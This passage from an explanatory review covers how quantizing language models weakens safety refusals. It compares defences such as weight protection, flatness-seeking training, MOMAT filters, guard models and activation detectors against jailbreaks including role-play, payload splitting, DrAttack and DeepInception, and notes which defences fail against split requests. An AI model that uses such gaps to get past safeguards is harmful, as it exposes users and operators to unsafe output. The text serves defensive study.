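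Much of the loss of refusals may have causes other than rounding. Three of the four quantization methods that Chen and colleagues studied also retrain the model, and even harmless training data can weaken refusals. The fourth, AWQ, doesn't retrain the model. The paper compares its 42.4% compliance with the original model's 0.3%, but only the AWQ figure comes from an attack that tries many sampling settings, such as different temperatures. Under that attack, the original complied with 18.2% to 29.8% of requests, depending on the setting, and AWQ's rate was 4.5 to 17.3 percentage points higher.

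Even these smaller increases are puzzling, because the 8-bit AWQ builds did almost as badly as the 4-bit ones. Rounding to 8 bits causes far smaller errors than rounding to 4 bits, and other studies found little change at 8 bits. Something besides rounding, such as the software or the prompt format, may have differed between the original model and the quantized builds.

The patching study includes one test that resembles a persona attack. The system prompt presents the model as a completely obedient agent, and the researchers also gave the quantization methods ten training examples of such obedience. In the worst cases, compliance rose by 82.6 points for Llama and 59.2 for Gemma, compared with 13.3 for Llama and 5.5 for Gemma with patching. Because the training examples contaminated the build, the test does not show how patching would change an ordinary build's response to a role-play prompt.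 None of the reported tests covers payload splitting.

### Keeping some weights at full precision

Leaving the most important weights unrounded can also repair refusal without retraining. For AWQ builds, Chen and colleagues kept these weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. This brought Llama's compliance under the sampling attack to within 1.3 points of the original model's at every setting.

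Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, use a different score to choose the weights. For each weight, they measure how sensitive the model's error on safety examples is to a small change, and subtract the same measure for general text. They do this for fairness too, add the scores and keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on harmful prompts in English, Korean and Arabic. The table gives the share of safe replies from Llama-3.1-8B on the multilingual set:

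| Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

The protected build was far safer than the original in Korean and Arabic. A method that only keeps original weights has no obvious way to add 50 points of safety. The remaining rounding errors may have pushed this build towards refusal, much as they did with Kaya's Llama, or the model may have begun to refuse more requests of every kind in those languages. Testing the build on harmless questions in Korean and Arabic would help to separate these possibilities. The researchers did find that general helpfulness was comparable on a standard English test.

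The main drawback is size. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, not counting scaling factors or a record of which weights are stored at which precision. Q8_0 uses 8.5 bits per weight. Someone with enough memory for the protected 4-bit build could run an 8-bit one instead, and most studies have found that 8-bit builds refuse about as often as their originals.

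Protecting only 20% of the weights makes the method more practical, lowering the average to about 6.4 bits per weight. At that setting, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 6.7% of one set of 300 English prompts, compared with 9.0% for ordinary AWQ and 9.7% for the original model. Those differences amount to seven and nine prompts, and ordinary AWQ had not raised the rate of harmful replies on this set. Al Hakim and colleagues varied the sampling settings but acknowledge that they did not test advanced or adaptive jailbreaks, so their results do not cover elaborate role-play or split requests.

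### Training that tolerates rounding

A developer can also try to make refusals robust before anyone quantizes the model. Liu and colleagues aim for a "flat" region of weights, where the model stays safe if its weights change slightly. They first give the model 100 steps of ordinary safety training. Then they repeatedly nudge the weights by a small random amount *v* in one direction and the opposite one, and compare the training loss *f*, which is lower when the model behaves more safely:

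[*f*(*θ* + *βv*) − *f*(*θ* − *βv*)] / 2*β*

Here *θ* stands for the current weights and *β* sets the size of the nudge. If the loss is lower on one side, the method moves the weights that way. Because each comparison uses nudged weights, training favours regions where neighbouring models are safe too. One version applies this step to all layers, and another only to the layers where nudges weaken safety most.

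The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, according to that benchmark's classifier:

| Training | 16-bit | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 10.7% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary safety training | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Followed by flattening of selected layers | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Followed by flattening of all layers | Not reported | 6.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training. Flattening selected layers made no further difference by this measure, although two other scoring methods showed falls of 1.0 and 3.7 points. Flattening all layers did better at this precision by all three measures, even though the paper presents layer selection as an improvement. Flattening only selected layers worked better when the researchers also rounded the activations to 4 bits.

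Flattening adds about 13% to the training time. The ordinary safety training reduces quality somewhat, raising perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4. The main results concern HarmBench requests without role-play or payload splitting. In Kaya's experiment, random disturbances did not reproduce the effect of real rounding errors, which is another reason for caution. Training against the rounding of specific formats might protect a model better, but the developer would have to guess which formats other people will use.

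### Filters outside the model

A filter checks the text going into or out of the quantized model without changing the model itself. MOMAT, which Li and colleagues propose for small devices, stores examples of harmful and harmless prompts in several collections grouped by theme. A separate encoder with 0.3 billion weights turns the user's prompt into a list of numbers. MOMAT then finds the most similar examples in every collection, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether to block the prompt. The encoder runs at full precision, so quantizing the chat model can't weaken it.

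Li and colleagues report that MOMAT matched the best existing defences on standard jailbreak benchmarks without refusing more harmless requests. They argue from its design that it should resist role-play, because it compares meaning rather than exact wording. A split request may be harder to catch, because the encoder has no step for joining fragments.

Much of MOMAT's advertised efficiency depends on special memory chips that perform calculations where the data is stored. They cut the search time for 100 prompts from about 15 seconds on a Raspberry Pi to about 3 millionths of a second. Most people running a local model don't have these chips, but the ordinary search on the Raspberry Pi takes only about 0.15 seconds per prompt, which many users would accept.

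A guard model is a safety classifier used as a filter. The 8-billion-weight *Llama Guard 3* is a common choice, and *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (2025) uses it to screen prompts sent to small models. A guard of that size needs more than twice the memory of a 3-billion-weight chat model at the same precision. An operator who quantizes the guard to save memory also has to test the guard's decisions.

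Some defences read the chat model's own activations instead of running a second large model. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) takes this approach for small models and adds no tokens to the prompt or reply. Its tests on Llama-2-7B include DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, and it reports strong resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks. Such a detector might still work after quantization because the refusal direction changes little, but an operator would need to test it on the actual build.

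Defences that work against one kind of jailbreak can fail badly against another. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) compares eight defences on Llama-2-7B against attacks including DrAttack, which splits requests into parts. Scores against DrAttack ranged from 0.18 to 0.96, where higher is better. SmoothLLM, which sends several copies of a prompt with random typing errors and combines the replies, scored lowest. Typing errors can disrupt a jailbreak that relies on a fragile string of gibberish, but a model can often still read and join the pieces of a split request. SmoothLLM also multiplies the computation for every prompt, a serious drawback on the modest hardware that people quantize models to run on.
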